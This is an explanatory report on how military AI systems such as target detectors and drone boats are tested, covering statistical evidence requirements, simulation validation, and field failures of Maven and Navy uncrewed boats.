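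Only a test with people can show whether crews ignore correct boxes, or accept wrong ones through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The tools for such tests are less mature than those for testing models. The department describes measures of human-machine teamwork as incomplete. Two of the 13 aspects, the value of a system's explanations to its users and emergence, had no ready-made measure. Emergence is unplanned behaviour that arises when parts of a system, or people and machines, interact.

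### Testing in realistic operations

In an operational test, a reconnaissance unit uses the detector in a mock battle. The opposing force has its own orders and can hide its trucks in barns, put out decoys or jam the radio. Testers measure whether the unit reports the right vehicles early enough for its commander to act. As with any weapon, they also judge suitability and survivability.

Free play is important in an exercise because an opponent following a script can't discover that the detector misses trucks parked against a wall and start parking them all there. A realistic exercise can also show that the requirements were wrong. For example, the detector might help every crew find more vehicles but send headquarters more reports than anyone has time to read.

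The cause of a failure is hard to find during an exercise, because the unit may fly only a few dozen missions and the weather, the opponent and the soldiers' fatigue all vary at once. If recall drops on the third day, the testers will need earlier test results to work out why. Testers should also introduce realistic conditions before the final stage. According to the Department of Defense, CDAO uses "operational testing" for any testing under realistic mission conditions, even early in development. That is broader than the formal operational test that a service holds before full production, so a vendor that claims its product has been through operational testing could mean either.

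### Monitoring and retesting after fielding

The army might first issue the detector to one unit, which limits the damage if something is wrong. Even a detector that passed every test can get worse, which testers call performance drift. This can happen when the fields turn brown in autumn, the enemy changes its camouflage, or mud covers the lens. Someone may also fit a new camera without thinking of it as a change to the AI.

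The easiest things to monitor are the number of boxes per hour and the share that soldiers reject. To count missed vehicles, people have to label a random sample of recorded flights by hand, including long stretches in which the model drew no box. The army should decide in advance how it will respond to the results. In the example, it retrains the model if recall in the monthly sample falls below 80 percent and withdraws the detector if it falls below 70.

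A retrained model has to go back through the earlier tests. Testers rerun the difficult clips they found in their searches, in case an old fault has returned. They then put the model back on the drone and repeat at least some of the tests with the whole system. Automated model tests take little extra work to repeat, but new trials with crews are slow and expensive, and a busy programme office will be tempted to skip them.

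### Where the 2025 guidebooks differ

The Pentagon issued two guidebooks for developmental testers in 2025, one on AI-enabled systems in February and one on autonomous systems in September. The first concentrates on machine learning, wherever it appears. The second also covers complex hand-written rules if they control a system that acts physically in the world.

The autonomy guidebook leaves out decision aids that do not act physically, so it seems not to cover the vehicle detector as long as the model only draws boxes. If the army let the same model steer the drone after a truck, the guidebook would apply. A soldier can ignore a wrong box on a screen, but a wrong box that steers the drone may take it over a school or into a hillside. The department says this shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. The model's recall would be the same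 in both cases, but a drone steered by the model would need many more tests of what happens after a mistake.

The guidebooks also differ in how much they emphasise simulation. For autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends "extensive use of modeling and simulation". It was more cautious in the earlier guidebook, stating that simulation could help early tests but was not yet ready for mission-informed testing of AI, which puts a system in realistic mission conditions. These positions are compatible, but a programme that relies on simulation has to show that its simulator is reliable enough for that use.

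### When a simulation counts as evidence

The army cannot film hundreds of enemy tanks in every kind of weather, but a computer simulation can generate the video overnight. Testers can also mix real and simulated elements, for example by inserting artificial tanks into live drone video while a real crew watches.

Pentagon policy requires simulations to go through verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended. Validation checks that its results match the real world closely enough for the purpose, and accreditation is an official's approval for one specific use. A simulator accredited for training drone pilots does not automatically qualify for testing the detector. Pilots hardly notice a slightly unnatural texture in the grass, but the model may depend on that texture. The Department of Defense therefore expects that simulations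 accredited for conventional systems will probably need fresh validation before testers use them for AI.

To validate the simulator for the vehicle detector, testers could film 200 real passes over a test range, with one vehicle in each, and rebuild the same passes in the simulator. Suppose the detector finds 160 vehicles in both the real and the simulated video, but only 10 of the 40 it misses in the real video are also missed in the simulation. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, about 8 would coincide by chance (20 percent of 20 percent of 200). The simulator would then reproduce the detector's average performance but be nearly useless for predicting which vehicles the detector will miss.

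Testers therefore need to compare simulated and real results separately for each condition, and to decide in advance how large a discrepancy they will accept. They should also hold back data from some real flights and check whether the simulator predicts the results. Even then, the validation covers only conditions like those compared, so a simulator's accuracy over dry fields in summer is little evidence of its accuracy in rain. A new version of the model may react to different flaws in the artificial video, so testers need to repeat part of the comparison. If the model was trained on footage from the same simulator, it may have learned the simulator's quirks and perform better there than outdoors.

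Failures found in simulation are easier to use than successes. If a simulated drone misses trucks beside hedges, the army can park a real truck beside a hedge and check whether the real drone misses it too. Even a thousand simulated successes are reliable evidence only to the extent that the simulation has been validated.

### The evaluation harness and actual practice

On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office based in Silicon Valley, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common way to test AI, with responses due by 24 March. The programme is called MYSTIC DEPOT, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). The agencies wanted an evaluation harness, which is software that gives every model the same tasks and scores the results the same way, regardless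 of who made the model. They also wanted benchmarks, which are the tasks and scoring rules, and a method for writing them that included "gaming resistance".

The specification covers much of the test sequence. The harness had to work on classified networks and on computers cut off from any network, simulate poor connections, and run automated attacks on models. It also had to let experts compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the agencies wanted to know whether teams of people and AI "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". This standard is stricter than the one in the vehicle example, where crews only had to improve on their own unaided work. A detector could meet the army's requirement but fail this one if it found more vehicles alone than with the crew.

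This kind of harness would be most useful for testing the model, because a computer can repeat those tests whenever a vendor releases a new version. That would help a department that wants new models in use within 30 days. It would be much less useful for testing how a system performs with muddy lenses, tired crews and opponents who hide their trucks. The request for "adversarial prompts" suggests that the agencies had language models in mind at least as much as vehicle detectors.

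There is little public evidence on how far programmes follow the guidance, partly because GAO's auditors did not review it. CDAO offers programmes a set of tools for testing models, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, but this does not mean it requires programmes to use them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the department "currently lacks standardized, enforceable AI safety benchmarks", especially for open-ended or adaptive uses. The March request also suggests this, since the department would have had less reason to ask industry for benchmarks if it already scored every vendor's models against common ones. Without such benchmarks, two programmes could each report 85 percent recall for their vehicle detectors even if one counted frames in the vendor's own footage and the other counted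 vehicles on sequestered flights.

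## How much testing does a performance claim need?

Two programmes that count trucks in the same way can both report a recall of 85 percent based on very different amounts of evidence. One may have found 17 of 20 trucks and the other 850 of 1,000. At the usual 95 percent confidence, the first result is compatible with a true recall of 62 to 97 percent, and the second with 83 to 87 percent. Testers can calculate in advance how many trials a claim will need, and the calculation is easiest for a test with no failures.

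### What a clean record proves

If a system fails in a share p of its uses, it gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, is good for about 30 or more trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

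At 95 percent confidence, 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. A claim of 99 percent reliability needs 299 trials without a failure, and a claim of 99.9 percent needs 2,995. If one trial fails, the testers can't just run another to replace it, because the 99 percent claim then needs 473 trials in all, with no second failure.

The 95 percent confidence level means that a system failing exactly 1 percent of the time would get through 299 trials without a failure only about once in 20 attempts. It is not the probability that this particular system is reliable, which also depends on what the testers knew about it beforehand. Even a good system will often fail the test. One that is 99.5 percent reliable fails half as often as the requirement allows, but has only a 22 percent chance of completing all 299 trials without a failure.

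Few weapons get close to 299 live trials. FlightGlobal reported that the US Navy's new anti-radar missile, the AARGM-ER, had three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal 2025, and only one succeeded. Even three successes would have been consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent. Testers can run more trials of an AI model when they can use recorded data. But they have to test it again after each retraining, and comparing versions takes more trials than testing one. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 trials of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting that retraining has halved a 1 percent failure rate.

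### Why 10,000 video frames are not 10,000 trials

The formula assumes independent trials, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. *Pack and Detect* (2018) reports that in a standard collection of 555 clips, the areas containing objects overlapped by 94.4 percent on average from one frame to the next. If the vehicle detector misses a truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, so testers learn very little from the second miss. Repeated frames are of little use in training either. *Analysing domain shift factors between videos and images for object detection* (2015) reports that about half the samples in a video training set were near-identical repeats, and that removing them hardly changed the accuracy of the resulting detectors.

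Statisticians correct for the similarity between results from the same flight by dividing the number of frames by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per flight and ρ is the correlation between results from the same flight. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if the detector is always right or always wrong for a whole flight. With 10,000 frames from 50 flights, 200 from each, and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, and the effective sample size is 10,000 / 20.9, or about 480.

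Even a correlation of 0.1 between frames from the same flight makes scores vary much more from flight to flight. If the detector found trucks in 90 percent of frames overall, a flight's score would typically differ from 90 percent by about 2 points if the frames were independent, but by about 10 points with a correlation of 0.1. Testers can estimate the correlation from the spread of flight scores if they have recorded which flight each frame came from.

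Longer flights hardly help, because with 50 flights and this correlation the effective sample can never exceed 500, however many frames the testers collect. Taking the same 10,000 frames from 100 flights would raise the effective sample to about 920. Published test sets can have the same weakness. The drone-video benchmark in *Vision Meets Drones* (2018) has 12,968 test frames, but they come from only 33 clips. At a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 320 independent frames.

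If the detector made no mistakes in the 10,000 frames, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.03 percent, but an effective sample of 480 supports a limit of only 0.6 percent. Kaur points out that even this figure is a first approximation, because it puts the reduced sample into the rule of three, while the design effect corrects the variance of an estimate. Miller explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that the usual remedy for grouped test items is to widen the margin of error according to how closely results within each group agree. If they agree completely, each group counts as a single observation. This remedy can fail when there are few items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares several methods on grouped questions, and only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups gave margins of the right width at every sample size.

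Wrongly assuming that trials are independent can overstate confidence more as a test gets longer. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), confidence calculated on that assumption climbs towards certainty as trials without failures accumulate. Under a cautious calculation that allows for dependence, confidence climbs more slowly, peaks and eventually falls, because a very long run without failures may mean either that the system is reliable or that the testers have been repeating much the same trial.

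### Rare targets and the mix of the test set

As with the launcher detector, most alerts are false when targets are rare. Suppose the vehicle detector scans 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military targets, with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. It finds 90 targets and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles, so only 90 of its 585 alerts are correct.

For half the alerts to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.9 percent. By the rule of three, testers could demonstrate that rate by running the system on about 330 independent civilian vehicles without a false alarm. Footage of ordinary traffic costs little to collect, so this is often the easier half of the testing.

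Recall is harder to establish, because a realistic sample contains so few targets. If a system finds 90 of 100 targets, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 95 percent, while the 9,900 other vehicles are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about half a percentage point. Testers therefore have good reason to add targets, as long as they then adjust the results to match the mix that soldiers will meet.

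*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how far measured accuracy can be off when the mix of test cases differs from the mix in use. It describes a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the classifier's accuracy there is 90.7 percent. Both testers worked correctly, and either could have reached that figure by measuring accuracy for cats and dogs separately and weighting the results by Germany's proportions.

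Wiesbrock proposes that customers and developers agree on a model of the conditions in which a system will operate, including how often each occurs, and then draw test cases from it. His main application is driverless trains. Railway operators can count level crossings and foggy mornings, but an army has to guess how often the enemy will park under trees, and the enemy can change its habits. A single score weighted by such guesses is therefore unreliable in military use. Publishing the results for each condition is safer, because a commander can reweight them when a guess turns out to be wrong.

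### Covering combinations of conditions

A representative sample is good for estimating an average but may never include an unusual combination of conditions, such as a low sun over wet ground. Five conditions (for example, height, terrain, light, weather and vehicle type) with four levels each make 4^5 = 1,024 combinations. Proving 99 percent reliability separately in each combination would take more than 300,000 trials without a failure.

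Design of experiments offers a cheaper plan. Each cell in this table is one flight, and its three digits give the levels of light, weather and vehicle type:

| | Terrain 1 | Terrain 2 | Terrain 3 | Terrain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Height 1** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 |
| **Height 2** | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| **Height 3** | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 3 |
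| **Height 4** | 4, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 4 | 2, 4, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

For any two conditions, the 16 flights in the table include every combination of levels exactly once. Fewer flights could not cover all 16 combinations. The design also allows fair comparisons, because each height occurs once with every type of terrain, light, weather and vehicle.

The 16-flight design covers only a quarter of the three-way combinations, 160 of 640. For example, at height 1 over terrain 1, the drone flies only in light 1. If light 2 is a low sun, and the detector loses trucks at that height and over that terrain only when the sun is low, none of the 16 flights will reveal the problem. Covering every three-way combination takes 64 flights. Sixteen flights also provide little information about failure rates, since each pair is tried only once. They are just enough to estimate the average effect of each level, but not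 to measure random variation. No design covers a condition that the planners left off the list.

Some evidence suggests that small combinations of input conditions matter most, at least in conventional software. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, tests of all three-way combinations found roughly 90 percent of the bugs in four studies. Assuming the same of a learned model is risky, because its behaviour can change abruptly between test points. But testers of such models have few alternatives. Measures of how much code a test has exercised work for ordinary programs but, according to NIST, the US standards institute, do not apply to many AI components. Coverage of the input conditions may then be the only way to judge whether a test was adequate.

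A dataset's coverage can also matter more than its size. Slides from a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission workshop describe models that detected aircraft in images of California. A model trained on 21,151 images from the south did worse on images from the north, but a model trained on only 10,849 northern images did not do worse in the south. The speaker looked for the explanation in the combinations of image features that one set contained and the other lacked.

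### The Pentagon's record in fiscal 2025

Weapon tests often fall short of what evaluators need. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the operational test office judged the testing behind 26 system evaluations to be adequate for 16, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4, proportions similar to those of the previous nine years. These figures cover military systems of every kind, and the office does not give separate ones for AI.

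The office gave six causes for the shortfalls:

- Some systems reached troops early without any operational test.
- Some test articles did not represent the system that the services fielded.
- Testers did not carry out the test properly or completely.
- Models and simulations were inadequate.
- There were too few data for a rigorous analysis.
- Ranges or instruments did not allow realistic conditions.

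More trials would fix only some of these problems. A thousand flights with the wrong version of a detector would give a precise estimate of the performance of software that nobody uses.

The office published 28 system evaluations that year. In 10 of them, it could not fully assess effectiveness, suitability or survivability because early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could judge, it found 4 effective (36 percent), compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. With only 11 systems, the difference may well be due to chance. If they were a random sample, 4 out of 11 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 11 to 69 percent.

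### Fielding first and gathering evidence in use

Some performance claims would take more testing than anyone can do before fielding a system. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. This figure again follows from the rule of three, applied to a rate of roughly one death per 100 million miles.

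They propose making a smaller claim. The developer estimates the chance of getting through a limited period without an accident, operates for that long, and uses a clean result to justify a longer period or a larger fleet. In a simple version of the calculation, testers start by assuming all failure rates are equally likely. After n clean uses, the chance that the next m will also be clean is then (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 299 clean flights, the chance of 30 more is 91 percent, and if those succeed, the army can fly another 33 at the same risk. Bishop and colleagues avoid the arbitrary starting assumption by asking assessors only for limits on their beliefs and calculating the worst case within those limits.

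Early use is informative because bad systems tend to fail early. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90 percent of newly certified airliner types have at most one accident in 10 million flights, and the other 10 percent have one in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces an accident risk of about one in 1,000. After 500 flights without an accident, the risk under the same assumptions falls to roughly one in 135,000, because a bad type would almost certainly have had an accident by then.

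How much evidence to demand before fielding a system depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Kaur calculates this for a system whose failure rate is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent, which the decision-maker considers equally likely before testing. If fielding a bad system is twice as harmful as delaying a good one, 138 trials without a failure are enough. If it is 100 times as harmful, 915 are needed. An army at war may reasonably accept 138 trials for a detector that only points out trucks to a soldier, but hardly for one that steers a weapon.

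The Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary, argues more broadly for gathering evidence in use in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), because forces learn a great deal about a system in training and operations, after formal testing has usually ended. For equipment that counters roadside bombs, the enemy may adapt so quickly that an update is needed within days or hours, and a long test would delay it too much. But the board considered current testing generally adequate for software that recognises major military vehicles, since the vehicles and the sensors change slowly. By that reasoning, the case for fielding the vehicle detector early is one of the weaker ones.

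Fielding a system on thin evidence works only if the army can tolerate a failure in its first uses. Together, ten of the steps described above, each with a 91 percent chance of success, carry about a 61 percent chance of at least one failure. Somebody must also look for the failures, such as by checking a sample of the footage for missed trucks. The board wants new systems to report their own performance data and the Pentagon to keep those data in a central repository.

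The system and its use must also stay much the same, because the calculation assumes a constant chance of failure. Even a move to a new region makes a failure-free record weaker evidence. In an autonomous-vehicle example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting support a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 0.899.

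The fiscal 2025 record is a reason to be cautious about promises to collect evidence later. The operational test office wants to use data from early operations in its evaluations, but early fielding was one of the sources that gave it too little data for those 10 reports. An army that fields a detector after 30 clean flights should therefore decide beforehand who will check the footage, how many flights they will check, and by what date.

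## Why do systems that pass their tests fail in the field?

An army that fields a detector after 30 test flights without a failure assumes that later flights will resemble those 30. That assumption can be wrong even when no enemy interferes. The scenes in front of the camera may differ from those in the training and test data, which is called distribution shift. The footage or equipment used in the test may have differed from what soldiers receive. Faults may appear only when engineers connect the model to sensors, radios and other software. Someone may update the system after it passes, or the conditions around it may change. Real failures often involve more than one of these causes. Deliberate manipulation is a different problem and needs its own tests.

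### The Air Force's missile detector

The best-known American example is an experimental target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. According to the original report, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had worked well in ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

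The 90 percent in the headline is Simpson's figure for the program's confidence in its own answers. Image models usually give each answer a confidence score, a number that is supposed to show how likely the answer is to be correct. Nobody had measured a 90 percent success rate that later fell to 25 percent. A 2026 article in Air Force Times also wrongly says the 25 percent result came from "real conditions", when Simpson was talking about a test.

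The first data had not included a view from above. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the published account doesn't show which change reduced accuracy the most. It also gives no accuracy figure for the first sensor, so the size of the drop is unknown.

Simpson blamed "the wrong training data". Engineers can fix that problem for a self-driving car by filming more pedestrians from more angles. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missile launchers are much harder to get, so military developers increasingly train models on artificial images. Simpson did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets. He did not name the program, so outsiders can't find out what became of it.

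### Maven outside the desert

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes how the project began with a successful demonstration. A startup received $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain kind of object appeared. The deputy defense secretary was impressed and approved the project in April 2017. By the end of the year, Maven's algorithms were in Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them.

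The demonstration had shown that a model could mark an object in some drone video, but not that it could do so in the operators' own footage or that white dots would help a team on a mission. The operators later found uses for the software with a contractor's help. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that time.

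Manson told The Wire China in a 2026 interview that Maven's algorithms eventually became good enough in desert conditions but failed when the military took them elsewhere. In the Philippines the objects were different and the background was mostly green. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks, cope with snow, or tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The training data had come largely from the places where American drones were already flying.

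The most widely repeated accuracy figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cites them alongside reporting by The New York Times, which is why some readers credit them to the wrong newspaper. The published numbers are roughly consistent, though they describe different things:

| Setting | Maven's accuracy | Reported by |
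|---|---|---|
| Tanks, in various kinds of imagery | About 60 percent (soldiers: 84 percent) | York, citing Bloomberg |
| Tanks in snow | 30 percent | York, citing Bloomberg |
| Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30 percent | Air Force Times, citing Bloomberg |
| Philippines | 30 percent or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, early in the invasion | 10 to 30 percent | The Wire China |

The comparison with soldiers is weaker than it looks because none of these accounts explains whether the soldiers and the algorithms saw the same images, how many images there were, or how often each raised a false alarm. Manson says the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms because it had no human baseline. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since an algorithm can search far more territory than people can and pass what it finds to a person for checking. That argument is reasonable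 for areas that nobody would otherwise search, but not for places where the detector replaces soldiers.

Manson said in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that the Americans in Ukraine responded by gathering more satellite imagery, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks outside Kyiv, and asked Microsoft, Amazon and other vendors to retrain the algorithms overnight. Detection scores began to recover. By May 2022, according to Kraus, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, with 267 on its busiest day. It is unclear whether Bloomberg's figure for snow describes the algorithms before or after this retraining. If it describes them afterward, the retraining did much more to fix the problem with tanks than the problem with winter conditions.

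Every American combatant command now uses Maven, including in the 2026 Iran campaign. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary signed a memo making it a program of record, which gives it dedicated funding. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of the project, has begun to accredit models against formal criteria. Each model gets a standard model card, a short document that describes it for users. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that two models had passed, one of them from Maven. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, one of Maven's objectives is accuracy that will "meet or exceed" human performance. There seems to be no public figure recent enough to show whether it has done so.

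Recognising ships is the latest difficulty. In 2023 the military began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". Some of the algorithms rely on video from boats with a single camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. A large collection of ship images won't reveal this problem unless some were taken through a wet lens on a small boat.

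### The drone-boat accidents

The U.S. Navy's drone boats show what can go wrong when the parts come from different companies. The Navy has been adding outside firms' autonomy software to small uncrewed boats so that it can use one company's hull with another's software. In April 2025 its drone-boat office announced a successful demonstration of the software that controlled boats built by BlackSea Technologies, and called it "a major step forward".

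Two accidents followed within a few months. In the first, a BlackSea vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention. In the second, during a July test off California meant to show the Pentagon's best drone boats, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix the software, another boat hit it at speed, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One of the two came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported both accidents in August 2025.

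A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. In Manson's account of what appears to be the towing accident, the boat accidentally switched into autonomous mode while under tow, then turned towards the captain in the water. The test stopped, and the team introduced new safety procedures.

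The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so the explanation rests mainly on anonymous sources. The Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The pause does not prove that L3Harris was at fault, and the company told Reuters that it stood by its product.

The April demonstration evidently did not reveal these faults. A team can show that boats follow commands in formation without learning what they do under tow, or when one program stops receiving messages from another. Stopping may be sensible for a lone boat that loses contact with its controller, but in a group moving at speed, a stopped boat is an obstacle, and the others need to know that it has stopped. It is not publicly known whether the boat off California stalled by design or by mistake.

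Faults in how two companies' products work together also tend to be no one's responsibility. In GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), which did not examine the accidents, Navy officials said that poorly defined responsibilities in the service's autonomy work caused inefficiency and confusion. The Navy agreed with GAO's three recommendations in March 2025, but all three were still open in June 2026.

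The US has since deployed the boats in its conflict with Iran. *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (Jeans, 2026) reported in March that BlackSea's boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft or GARC, had logged over 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrol. Its average speed was therefore about five knots, while its maker advertises 22. The patrols are good evidence that the boat can stay at sea, but weaker evidence about how it behaves at speed among other drones. A source also told Jeans that one GARC had become inoperable during another failed test in the Middle East in the weeks before the report, but the cause is not public.

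In July 2026, three of Saronic's boats struck a naval maintenance facility in Iran, the first American use of sea drones in an attack (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). Days later, a GARC, an uncrewed boat, took part in its first live-fire exercise, the sinking of a retired warship off Hawaii (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*). Operators can steer a GARC by hand or let it follow a target by radar, so an exercise or patrol reveals little about the autonomy software unless the Navy reports which mode the boat was in.

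### How an update weakens old evidence

Retraining Maven overnight was probably the right decision in February 2022, because the existing algorithm found only a tenth of the tanks. But each new version made the earlier test results less relevant. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that an AI system that was ready when the military deployed it can become "un-ready" after retraining or as its performance drifts.

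An updated system may need many new trials, even if the old version passed hundreds without a failure. Suppose engineers update such a detector and estimate a 10 percent chance that the update introduced a fault that makes it fail in 5 percent of uses. The old trials can't show whether the fault exists, because they tested the old version. If the detector almost never fails without the fault, it must pass 47 new trials in a row to bring the 10 percent chance below 1 percent. If the fault would instead cause failures in 1 percent of uses, the detector must pass 239.

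A computer can run 239 trials on recorded images in minutes, but the same number at sea with real boats could take months. Teams that update their software every few weeks therefore have to decide which old results they can keep. If engineers have changed only the colours on the user's screen, the results for the model still hold, though those for its users may not. If they have retrained the model, they should assume that all its earlier results are out of date until tests show otherwise.

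An update can change which cases a system gets wrong without changing its average score. Suppose the old and new versions of a detector each find 85 of the same 100 trucks, but the new version finds ten that the old one missed and misses ten that the old one found. Soldiers who learned over several months that the old version struggled with trucks under trees may keep watching the trees while the new version misses trucks on bridges. Testers can catch this by comparing the two versions truck by truck, and they should tell users what they find.

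Test evidence also gets weaker when the battlefield changes while the software stays the same. Before the war, an algorithm that labelled every tank-shaped object as a tank might have been correct. Once wrecks filled the battlefield, the same label became a mistake, because analysts assessing damage needed to know which tanks still worked.

### What testers can do about it

The most obvious remedy is to test in more conditions. Browne and Bailey criticise technology readiness levels, which the Pentagon uses to rate a technology's maturity from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in operations). A model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose additional criteria, including the quality of the data and evidence from a wide range of scenarios, and accept that an AI system may need thousands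 of simulated sorties. Their argument for this framework would be more persuasive with evidence that programs using it had fewer failures.

Testers can also estimate how much accuracy a model will lose in a new region. They can leave a whole region out of the training data, test the model there, and repeat this for each region in turn. If accuracy typically falls from 80 percent to 40 percent in the omitted region, commanders should expect a similar drop in the next war. They won't know the exact figure, and the next place may be more unusual than any in the collection. Predicting that Ukraine would have snow was easier than knowing in advance that the algorithms would be needed there.

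Another remedy is a runtime monitor that warns the user about unfamiliar inputs, such as the fog in the reconnaissance-drone example. The Air Force case shows why such a monitor shouldn't rely on the model's own confidence. If the program's confidence was around 90 percent, a rule that sent every answer below 80 percent to an analyst might have sent almost none, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong. A monitor that compares the image with the training data could probably detect snow or an overhead view. It would have more trouble detecting a change in the right answer, since a wrecked tank looks a lot like a working one. A monitor also can't replace the model. In Ukraine, even a perfect one would only have warned the Americans to stop relying on Maven, and they would still have needed another way to find the tanks.

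Declaring a system's operating limits takes fewer resources. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets at the front because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives against targets in the open. This limit is useful because a soldier can tell whether it applies.

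Some American planners have a riskier limit in mind for the Pacific. In Bateman and Manson, Manson reports the argument that in a declared war zone at sea, once civilian ships have had time to leave, an algorithm need only detect that something is there, not identify it. This would make a mediocre detector usable, but only if the zone is empty of civilians and friendly forces. The algorithm can't check that, and a fishing boat with a broken radio may not have heard the warning. Limits of any kind are also hard to keep in wartime. Forces in Ukraine, for example, will be tempted to use a detector approved only for deserts if they have no other.

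Monitoring and retesting can catch what earlier tests missed, but somebody has to work out what the system should have reported. Analysts can label a sample of the footage by hand in peacetime, but during an invasion they are busy, and nobody can drive out to check whether a shape in the snow was a tank. Retraining takes time too. As Manson points out, this matters most in the opening days of a war, when the algorithms are least likely to suit the terrain and the enemy's equipment.

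None of these methods would help much with the drone boats. To find faults between components, engineers need to break the connections on purpose by delaying a message, cutting a link, restarting one program while the other keeps running, or switching modes while the boat is under tow. They can do much of this in a simulator or with boats tied to a dock before putting a person nearby. They will not find every fault, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly as companies add software, but a sudden start under tow and a stall in front of another boat are both easy to think of.

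### Does a failed test show that testing works?

Military officials can fairly reply that tests are supposed to find failures, since tests that never find any are probably too easy. When Reuters asked about the drone boats, a Pentagon spokesperson described the trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry".

This is a good defence in the Air Force case, because the program was experimental, it failed on data rather than on a battlefield, and a general described the failure in public. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a similar success from an Air Force experiment with AI tools for planning operations. The tools made subtle mistakes, such as failing to account for the right kind of sensor for the weather, but officers found them before anyone acted on the plans. Noticing subtle mistakes takes expertise, so the experiment is also a warning about giving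 such tools to less experienced staff.

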